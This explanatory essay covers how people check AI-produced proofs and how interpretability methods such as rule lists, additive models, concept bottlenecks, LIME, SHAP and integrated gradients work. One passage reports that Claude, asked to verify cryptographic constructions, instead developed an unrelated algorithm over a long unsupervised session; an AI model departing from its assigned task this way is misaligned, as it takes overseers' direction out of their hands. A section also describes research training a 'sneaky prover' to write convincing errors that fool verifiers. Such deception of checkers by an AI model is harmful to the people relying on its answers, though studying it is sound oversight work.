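A model's record matters much less when people can check the answer itself. Someone factoring 8051 by hand might try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication, and the check is equally reliable whether the answer came from a mathematician, a black-box model or a guess.

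A claim that a number is prime can be harder to check than a claim that gives its factors. If a model says that 8053 is prime, it is right, but no single multiplication confirms it.

Computer scientists have studied this gap between finding and checking for decades, often using a problem called 3-SAT. The problem can be described with a row of switches and a list of conditions, each naming three switch positions and requiring at least one of them. A condition might say that switch 1 is on, switch 4 is off or switch 9 is on. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. A proposed setting is easy to check by reading down the list, but finding one that works may be very hard, since 100 switches have about 10³⁰ possible settings.

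### Results that no test could confirm

The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, was a widely used conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is. It said that there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of switches. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, the new algorithm needs roughly

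2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, where the O allows for a constant factor. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* eventually falls below any constant, so no *c* can satisfy the hypothesis.

Nobody could have confirmed this by running the algorithm on examples. With natural logarithms, the fraction is about 0.71 for a million switches and still about 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰, more switches than any computer could hold. A good record on practical cases would have been almost irrelevant, because the claim is about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

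The same is true of two other results from that month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, as −5, 2 and 3 do. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The standard methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, respectively. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that take on the order of *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone would save only about 1% of the work, and the constant factors in the new algorithms are enormous, so they would be no faster in practice.

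Most experts had believed that no such algorithms existed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier that lists the reasons for believing this about 3SUM. The main one was that many people had tried to find a faster algorithm and failed, which the draft calls "not mathematical evidence". Decades of failure with the methods people had tried turned out to be a poor guide to what a new method could do.

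Claude, an Anthropic model, found the 3SUM and shortest-paths algorithm. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography, but it developed the algorithm instead. The session produced 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic then shared the algorithm with the two researchers, who simplified it and worked out further consequences.

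Their paper explains why the algorithm is fast. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into a question about certain entries in the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual fast methods for multiplying matrices calculate every entry. The new algorithm skips calculations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried a similar approach with different algebraic formulas and failed. They also identify limits of the method. For example, it does not give a faster way to find four numbers that add up to zero.

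This proof is the kind of working a student would show at school, but Claude may have found the main idea in a very different way. Nobody needs to know how Claude found it, because that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. New data isn't a concern either, since the proof covers every list of numbers, including lists nobody has tried.

Being able to check answers also makes an unreliable model useful. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems on October 6, 2026, its model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). That rate is acceptable in mathematics because people can discard the failed attempts and keep the proofs that pass, whereas nobody would consult a diagnostic system that was right one time in ten.

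### What Lean checks

Checking a long proof by reading it is slow and error-prone. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, can do much of this work. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's formal language, and the software checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already checked. It doesn't accept a step because it seems obvious or because the author or model has a good record.

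Lean does not check that the formal theorem means what people think it means. Suppose a model offers a verified proof that "there are two whole numbers whose product is 8051". 1 × 8051 is enough to prove this, so a user who wanted smaller factors has learned nothing. The theorem should have required both numbers to be greater than 1. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) made this point about the ETH result, which came with a public Lean version.

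Such theorems need many more definitions than the factoring example, including what counts as an algorithm and as one step of it. If a definition allowed an algorithm to do unlimited work in one step, a "fast" algorithm would be easy to find. In June 2026, *Respect the P v NP Problem* said that computational complexity was very messy to state formally, and that AI could not produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact in the field. Models overcame that difficulty within months, but people still have to read the definitions, which is a much smaller task than reading the proof.

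Readers also need to know which results Lean has checked. For ETH, the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. An Anthropic model formalised Alman and Vassilevska Williams's main theorems, including those on 3SUM and shortest paths for whole numbers, after they had finished writing. The formalised results don't include their versions for arbitrary real numbers, so confidence in those comes from the written proof.

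### Proofs that nobody understands yet

A person can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a manuscript by Johan Håstad and checking each step. When Fortnow began to present the details, the supervisor, Michael Sipser, wanted the intuition instead, which Fortnow could not give.

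Many mathematicians had a similar experience with the proofs of October 2026. One settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that even if some assignment of values satisfies 99% of a long list of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% can be as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. OpenAI's proof had a Lean version, but on the night of its release Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". According to Aaronson's *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026), about three weeks later Moshkovitz had studied the proof with several colleagues and an OpenAI model, and was giving talks that offered other researchers a "mental map" of it.

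Henry Yuen had proved a weaker form of another of the theorems in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the new proof is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean version, but says he needs time to digest it. In *Even more on AI and math*, a writer whose own open problem an AI had solved was glad to know which way the answer went but dissatisfied with the proof, which gave little intuition, introduced a lot of notation, and seemed to push on through complications where most people would have looked for something simpler.

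These mathematicians do not generally doubt the results. They want to understand the proofs because the ideas in them may help with other questions. Aaronson expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas once they understand them. This has already happened in the work on 3SUM, where Alman and Vassilevska Williams studied Claude's algorithm, turned it into a way of answering repeated queries about a matrix product, and used that to refute three more conjectures.

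Simpler proofs of the ETH result also appeared quickly. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions that aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they credit the main ideas to themselves but used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore ways of proving it.

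Mathematicians accepted proofs they had not understood long before AI wrote any. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous ones and trusted the authors and other people who had, hopefully, read them. A Lean check is probably better evidence than such trust that a proof is correct, but not every result in OpenAI's release had one. Ordinary mistakes still happen. Aaronson mentions that a sign error forced the retraction of a result on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

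### Training models to write checkable solutions

Most reasoning is in prose, which Lean cannot check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* says that the correctness of an earlier set of research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review. Developers would therefore like models to write solutions that less expert readers can check.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder to follow. The reward depended on the last line, so making the earlier lines clearer did not increase it.

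Their remedy was a game between models. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger "helpful prover" earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky prover" earned them for incorrect solutions that it accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both provers' solutions and repeated the process. The sneaky prover was necessary because a verifier trained only on unintended mistakes might accept any solution that looked tidy.

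During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

People also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same game trained one model to write clearly and another to write convincing errors, and hurried readers could not reliably tell the two models' solutions apart. A persuasive style would not help a sneaky prover that had to submit its solutions to Lean. Kirchner and colleagues also had to know the answers to the problems in advance to reward the right prover.

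### Questions with no checker

A diagnosis can't be checked by a quick calculation like multiplying 83 by 97. A biopsy or the course of the illness may later show whether it was right, which is too late to help with the first decision but still adds to the model's record. London's approach suits this kind of question best, particularly in fields such as medical imaging, where there are many similar cases. It works less well for rare diseases, and it is hard to apply when doctors act on a prediction and so change the outcome that would have tested it.

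Forecasts often provide too few results to build a useful track record. Suppose a model predicts each year whether there will be a recession, and is right nine times in ten years. By the usual statistical standard, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to over 99%, even if conditions stayed the same. A forecast about the next fifty years can't be checked until long after people have made decisions based on it.

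Even the passage of time may not show whether advice was good. Someone who turns down a job on a model's advice will never find out how the job would have gone. People also disagree about what makes a life or a career go well, so there may be no agreed answer to compare with the advice. A survey of user satisfaction would partly measure how pleasant the advice was to hear.

People can check parts of an answer even when the model doesn't show its working. A doctor can look up the blood result that a model cites, and a house buyer can recalculate the monthly repayments on a mortgage. These checks catch some serious mistakes, but a recommendation also depends on how the model weighed the facts. The buyer can confirm the repayments without learning whether the model gave any weight to the risk that they might lose their job.

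## Why not use only models whose working can be read?

For some decisions, people could use only readable models. When the inputs are a few meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences, a model that fits on an index card can be about as accurate as a black box. Readable models are harder to build for pictures and text. Researchers have built partly readable models for both, but these are less accurate, need far more computing power, or leave much of the calculation as opaque as before.

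### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of explaining a black box with a second, simpler model built to imitate it.

If a second model built to explain a black box matched it completely, people could use the second model alone. If it sometimes differs, people can't rely on its explanations. When 90% of them are right, a judge has no way of knowing which 10% are wrong. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, since the calculation itself is then the explanation.

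Even 90% may overstate how well one model explains another, because it measures whether their answers match, not whether they reach them in the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could approximate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

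Rudin's argument works well against imitations of a whole model, but an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For the counting network with two switches, "if both switches are on, the output is 0" is always true, but it leaves out the other three cases, so it can't replace the network. Similarly, the researchers who edited a photographer's tag out of horse pictures learned something true about the classifier without explaining the rest of it.

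Rudin would reply that partial explanations often omit the part that matters. In one of Rudin's examples, a heat map shows which parts of a dog's photograph count as evidence for "Siberian husky". The map for "transverse flute" looks almost identical for the same photograph. Both maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help someone who can test it, such as an engineer who can change the input and see what happens. A defendant at a bail hearing usually can't do this, so Rudin's argument for using readable models instead is stronger for court decisions than for debugging, although Rudin applies it to both.

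Readable models also have practical advantages in court. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Its score also ignores how serious the current charge is. A judge who could read the model would notice this and allow for it.

### A rule list for predicting arrests

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used a program called CORELS to produce one from ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

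1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That list is the whole model. In tests on people whose records had not been used to build the lists, CORELS rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. The rule lists were also as accurate as random forests, a much more complicated method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

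The list looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong answers + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the errors by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds them up rule by rule and rules out whole families at once. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.34. If the first two rules of another list already add up to 0.35 in errors and rule costs, no later rules can bring that down, and CORELS discards every list that begins with those two.

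When CORELS has examined or discarded every possibility, it has proved that no better list exists. This took less than a minute on the Broward County data. The proof covers only the training data and lists built from the conditions the researchers supplied, so it does not guarantee accuracy on new defendants.

Anyone can now object to the model. It predicts an arrest for an 18-year-old man with no record but not for an 18-year-old woman with no record, and a court might refuse to treat them differently. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on such lists, which do not show what causes arrests or weigh the harm of wrongly detaining someone against that of wrongly releasing them. The model is also wrong about one person in three, so it may be a poor basis for detention even though it is easy to read.

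The comparison with COMPAS is also more relevant to secrecy than to complexity. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it. The random forests are better evidence that a complicated model adds little here.

Some researchers doubt that "interpretable" is a clear enough category to build rules on. *No silver bullet* points out that the term has no rigorous definition and argues that supposedly interpretable models need explaining too. The Florida list needs explaining if a 40-year-old with one prior offence asks why it predicted "no arrest", because the last rule is just "otherwise". The reader has to work back through the other three rules to find that being over 23 with no more than three prior offences was enough. That is easy with three rules but not with 200, and Rudin says that older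 methods may use 200 conditions where five would do.

### Adding up curves

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve. To make a prediction, a person or a computer reads one number off each curve and adds them to a fixed starting value:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃) + …

For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, and lower scores mean smaller probabilities.

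Suppose a lender uses such a model to predict whether applicants will fail to repay. The numbers here are invented.

| Input | Applicant's value | Number from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −2.5 |
| Late payments in two years | 3 | +1.2 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 90% | +0.9 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | +0.4 |
| Total | | 0.0 |

The predicted risk is 50%. If the applicant cut the share of credit in use to 30%, where the curve might be at −0.5, the total would fall to −1.4 and the risk to about 20%. The lender can give the applicant these figures as the reason for the decision, and they are exactly the figures the model used.

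The curves in this model can bend, whereas those in basic logistic regression are straight lines. For example, the risk might stay flat until an applicant has used 60% of the credit limit and then climb steeply. Doctors can also look for odd patterns in this way, as Caruana's team did with an additive model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia.

But separate curves can't represent everything. In the two-switch task, the model would need *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0) and *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(1) to be low, and *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(1) and *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0) to be high. This is impossible because the two low sums contain the same four numbers as the two high sums, so they must have the same total. Developers can solve this by adding a small grid of values for a particular pair of inputs. A person can read a few such grids, but a model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs that might each need one.

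### Is there a price in accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, though many researchers assume they are. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of data whose columns are already meaningful. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict who would default on credit, and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize after entering an additive model instead. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data.

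Rudin had earlier worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the methods differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, and a contest on a fixed dataset would not show them.

Most of these examples come from Rudin's own projects, and simple models do not always do best on tabular data. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, neural networks were clearly more accurate than logistic regression. Other readable models might have done better, since curves or rules can capture patterns that straight lines miss, but building such a model takes skill and time. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* takes the less optimistic view that many interesting real problems cannot be modelled adequately in a readable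 form. It also cites an argument, similar to London's, that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average.

Rudin expects good readable models to exist because many models usually fit a finite set of data nearly as well as the best one. She calls this group the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simple one can approximate well, and therefore some that are both simple and accurate. Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr have developed this general argument more formally.

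However, a large group of accurate models could consist entirely of complicated ones. Rudin suggests treating similar scores from very different methods as a practical sign that the group includes simple models. Different methods do score about the same on re-arrest data, perhaps because so much depends on events that no form records. In recognizing objects in photographs, though, deep networks do much better than older methods.

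A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for anyone who wants reasons for a decision, because two equally accurate models may refuse the same applicant for different reasons, or only one of them may refuse. Rudin sees this as freedom to choose the model that experts find most sensible. To the applicant, though, the decision may seem to have depended on which model the lender chose.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. This seems hard to object to, because a hospital could still use a more accurate black box but would know how much accuracy it was gaining.

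### Concepts for pictures

A judge can understand a rule about prior offences, but a rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to anyone, so a readable image model has to use larger parts of the picture. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, though harder to train.

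A concept bottleneck model bases its answer on named concepts. The network first estimates whether each concept is present, and a simple final layer calculates the answer from those estimates alone. To identify a bird, it might use "yellow legs" and "blue wings". Experts or language models usually choose the concepts in advance, but their choices may not suit the task. One set of concepts for skin images included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show.

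In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) took the concepts from a trained black box instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first one's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. GPT-4.1 suggested a name for each feature from pictures that did and did not activate it, then marked about a thousand pictures per concept as showing it or not. The researchers then trained a new layer to detect the named concepts and a final layer to turn them into an answer.

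The table shows the percentage of right answers when an average of about five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the evidence for or against each possible answer.

| Task | Original black box | New method | Best earlier concept method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.67 | 73.70 | 69.12 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.37 | 72.75 | 64.55 |
| 1,000 kinds of object | 76.15 | 72.18 | 62.20 |

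The new method lost three to seven percentage points, with the largest loss on the medical task. De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that black-box models still do better. The method has run on 1.3 million training pictures, with 2,648 concepts. At the prices the team paid, naming and marking that many concepts would cost a little over $400.

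In return, users can sometimes see where a wrong answer came from. In one case the model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis.

But the concept names may be misleading, because training can cause a concept's number to carry extra information about the answer, a problem called leakage. De Santis and colleagues demonstrated this with an earlier method that marked each concept only on pictures of the classes it was supposed to describe. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model came close to the black box's accuracy using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Such a model's explanations would be easy to read but meaningless.

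Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage, but De Santis and colleagues found that their own method still did far better than chance when random words were used as the concepts. They also point out that only the last step is readable. If the model detects "yellow legs", the user can see how that affected the answer but not why the network detected them, so the detection could rely on a shortcut that the user can't see.

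### Language models with most connections removed

In an ordinary network, each unit connects to many others, which makes any one calculation hard to isolate. To try to make the internal steps readable, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

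The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do it, freezing all the others at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model could still do its task with everything outside a circuit frozen, but it did much worse with only the circuit frozen.

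Another circuit handled nested lists, which need two closing brackets instead of one. It estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket, and their test confirmed this. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so in this case studying the readable model revealed a fault in ordinary ones too.

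Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Explaining each of three circuits by hand also took a researcher about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

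### A large language model with a readable last step

Guide Labs, an AI company, has applied the concept approach to a much larger language model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It generates text by filling in blocks of hidden tokens, but the readable part comes just before the output. There the software splits the network's final activations into three parts:

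final activations = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known concepts are about 33,000 topics and styles that another model labelled in the training text. Steerling formed about 100,000 more concepts during training, without labels. The remainder is whatever the concepts do not capture. Since the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. The arithmetic is like that of the lender's additive model, with concepts in place of late payments.

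According to Guide Labs, concepts supply over 84% of the contributions to the model's output. That figure includes the discovered concepts, which did not come with human descriptions, so it does not mean a person could read 84% of the model's reasons. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues kept the remainder in the design because leaving it out reduced the model's abilities in smaller trials, according to the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

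Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of openly available models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is encouraging, but those models also differ in their data and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of readability on performance. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and found that the layer lowered performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with model size. They also traced a mid-training decline on two benchmarks to hiding too many tokens at once, a problem unrelated to concepts.

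They state that they do not consider the whole model understandable to humans, although the phrase "inherently interpretable" may suggest otherwise. A large conventional network still calculates how active each concept is. Leakage is possible here too. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make the label misleading even though the arithmetic was right.

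Changing a concept inside the network is one way to check whether its label is accurate. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 concepts on a late version of the model from its main training run. Strengthening a concept brought the topic into the text more reliably than asking for it in the prompt, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. The researchers attributed this to the absence of such changes in the model's training, and added a phase that included them to the next stage.

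## Which inputs decided the answer, and can the methods that say so be believed?

Attribution methods can give useful evidence about which inputs a model's answer depended on, but people often use the scores to answer questions that the methods don't address. The most common mistake is to treat a score as a prediction of how the answer would change if that input changed. Several popular methods predict this badly, and a few can produce almost the same heat map after researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers.

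Most of these post-hoc methods belong to one of four families: those that fit a simple model, those that divide a score among the inputs, those that measure slopes, and those that search for a change that would reverse the decision.

### Hiding parts of the input

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs nothing from a model except its answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain why a model classified a photograph as a wolf, the software takes these steps:

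1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original.
5. It finds the simple weighted sum of patches that best reproduces the recorded probabilities, using only a few patches, such as ten.

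The patches with the largest positive weights in that sum are the explanation. For text, the software removes words instead of greying out patches. In symbols, it chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *w*·*z*′)²

where *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ lists which patches are still present in it, *f*(*z*) is the model's output and π(*z*) is the copy's closeness to the original.

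Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly, using 20 pictures of wolves and huskies in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

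This was a small experiment without a comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The shortcut also suited LIME, because snow fills whole patches. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME could not explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro". Greying out some patches leaves the others sepia, so no particular patch is responsible.

They also tested LIME on models whose workings they knew, simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews trained to use at most ten words for any one review. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. A large neural network has no such list to check LIME's answers against. Its output may also depend on combinations of patches in ways that no weighted sum can reproduce, even for copies close to the original. The software can report how well the sum fits the copies, so users can at least detect this problem.

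### Sharing out the score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payment is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. The software starts from the average, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. Since the change can depend on which inputs have already been revealed, the software averages each input's changes over every possible order.

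Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a credit score of 70. The average score is 50 for all applicants, 60 for those with this applicant's income, and 40 for those with this applicant's debt.

| Order | Change when income is revealed | Change when debt is revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 50 to 60: +10 | 60 to 70: +10 |
| Debt, then income | 40 to 70: +30 | 50 to 40: −10 |
| Average | +20 | 0 |

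Income gets 20 points and debt gets 0. These are the Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, and they add up to the 20-point difference between the average score and this applicant's.

Debt changed the score by 10 points in both orders, but in opposite directions, so the changes averaged to zero. This could happen if people with large debts usually struggle to repay, but those who also have high incomes mostly have a mortgage that another bank has already approved.

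A debt value of 0 therefore doesn't mean the applicant's debt made no difference. The score of 60 is an average over the different debts of people with this income. This applicant's debt gives a score of 70, so some other debts must give less than 60. Changing only the debt figure on the form could lower the score by more than 10 points.

For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

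φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *F* is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The quantity *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

A lender could avoid the problem by publishing *v*(*S*) for every set, which means four numbers here but more than a million for a form with 20 entries. Calculating that many is usually impractical, so SHAP software estimates Shapley values from samples. One version fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, and weights the samples so that the fit produces Shapley values. To save work, the software often assumes that the inputs are independent. It may then give the model an impossible applicant to score, with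 a teenager's age and a pensioner's work history.

Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values by proving that they are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every combination of the other inputs. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but none guarantees that an input with a score of zero has no effect.

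Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an even starker example. Their model has two switches:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When switches x1 and x2 are both on, the output is 1. Having x1 on guarantees this output, so turning off x2 changes nothing. But if all four combinations of settings are equally likely, the Shapley value is 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. The average output is 0.75. Learning that x1 is on raises the expected output by 0.25 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x2 is known to be on, which averages to 0. Learning that x2 is on raises the expected output by 0.5 if x1 is unknown and doesn't change it if x1 is known to be on, which averages to 0.25.

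Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP can mislead people. They propose keeping Shapley's rule but replacing the expected output it divides with a value that depends on whether fixing a set of inputs guarantees the answer. In the simplest version, a set has a value of 1 if it guarantees the answer and 0 otherwise, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. This matches what most people would mean by "the input that decided the answer", but proving a guarantee for a large network is much harder than estimating an average.

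### Measuring slopes

Gradient methods use the network's internal calculations. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input, and each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly. Training uses the same mathematics to adjust weights, so software can quickly calculate the slopes for every pixel of a photograph and display them as a heat map.

The slope of a model's output with respect to an input can be zero even when that input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, although *x* is the only thing that could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

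Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a neutral starting input, called the baseline, to the actual one:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *F* is the network, *x* is the actual input and *x*′ is the baseline, which for photographs is often a black picture. As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, which averages to ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions of all the inputs always add up to that change. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps.

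The result depends on the baseline. If a pixel has the same value in the picture and the baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero, so its attribution is zero too. With a black baseline, the black patches around a panda's eyes would get zero attribution even if the network relied on them.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ when both are applied correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. The baseline values are 0 and 0, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

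They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved new versions with different conditions. Such proofs help users who know which conditions matter for their question, but they don't show users how to determine that.

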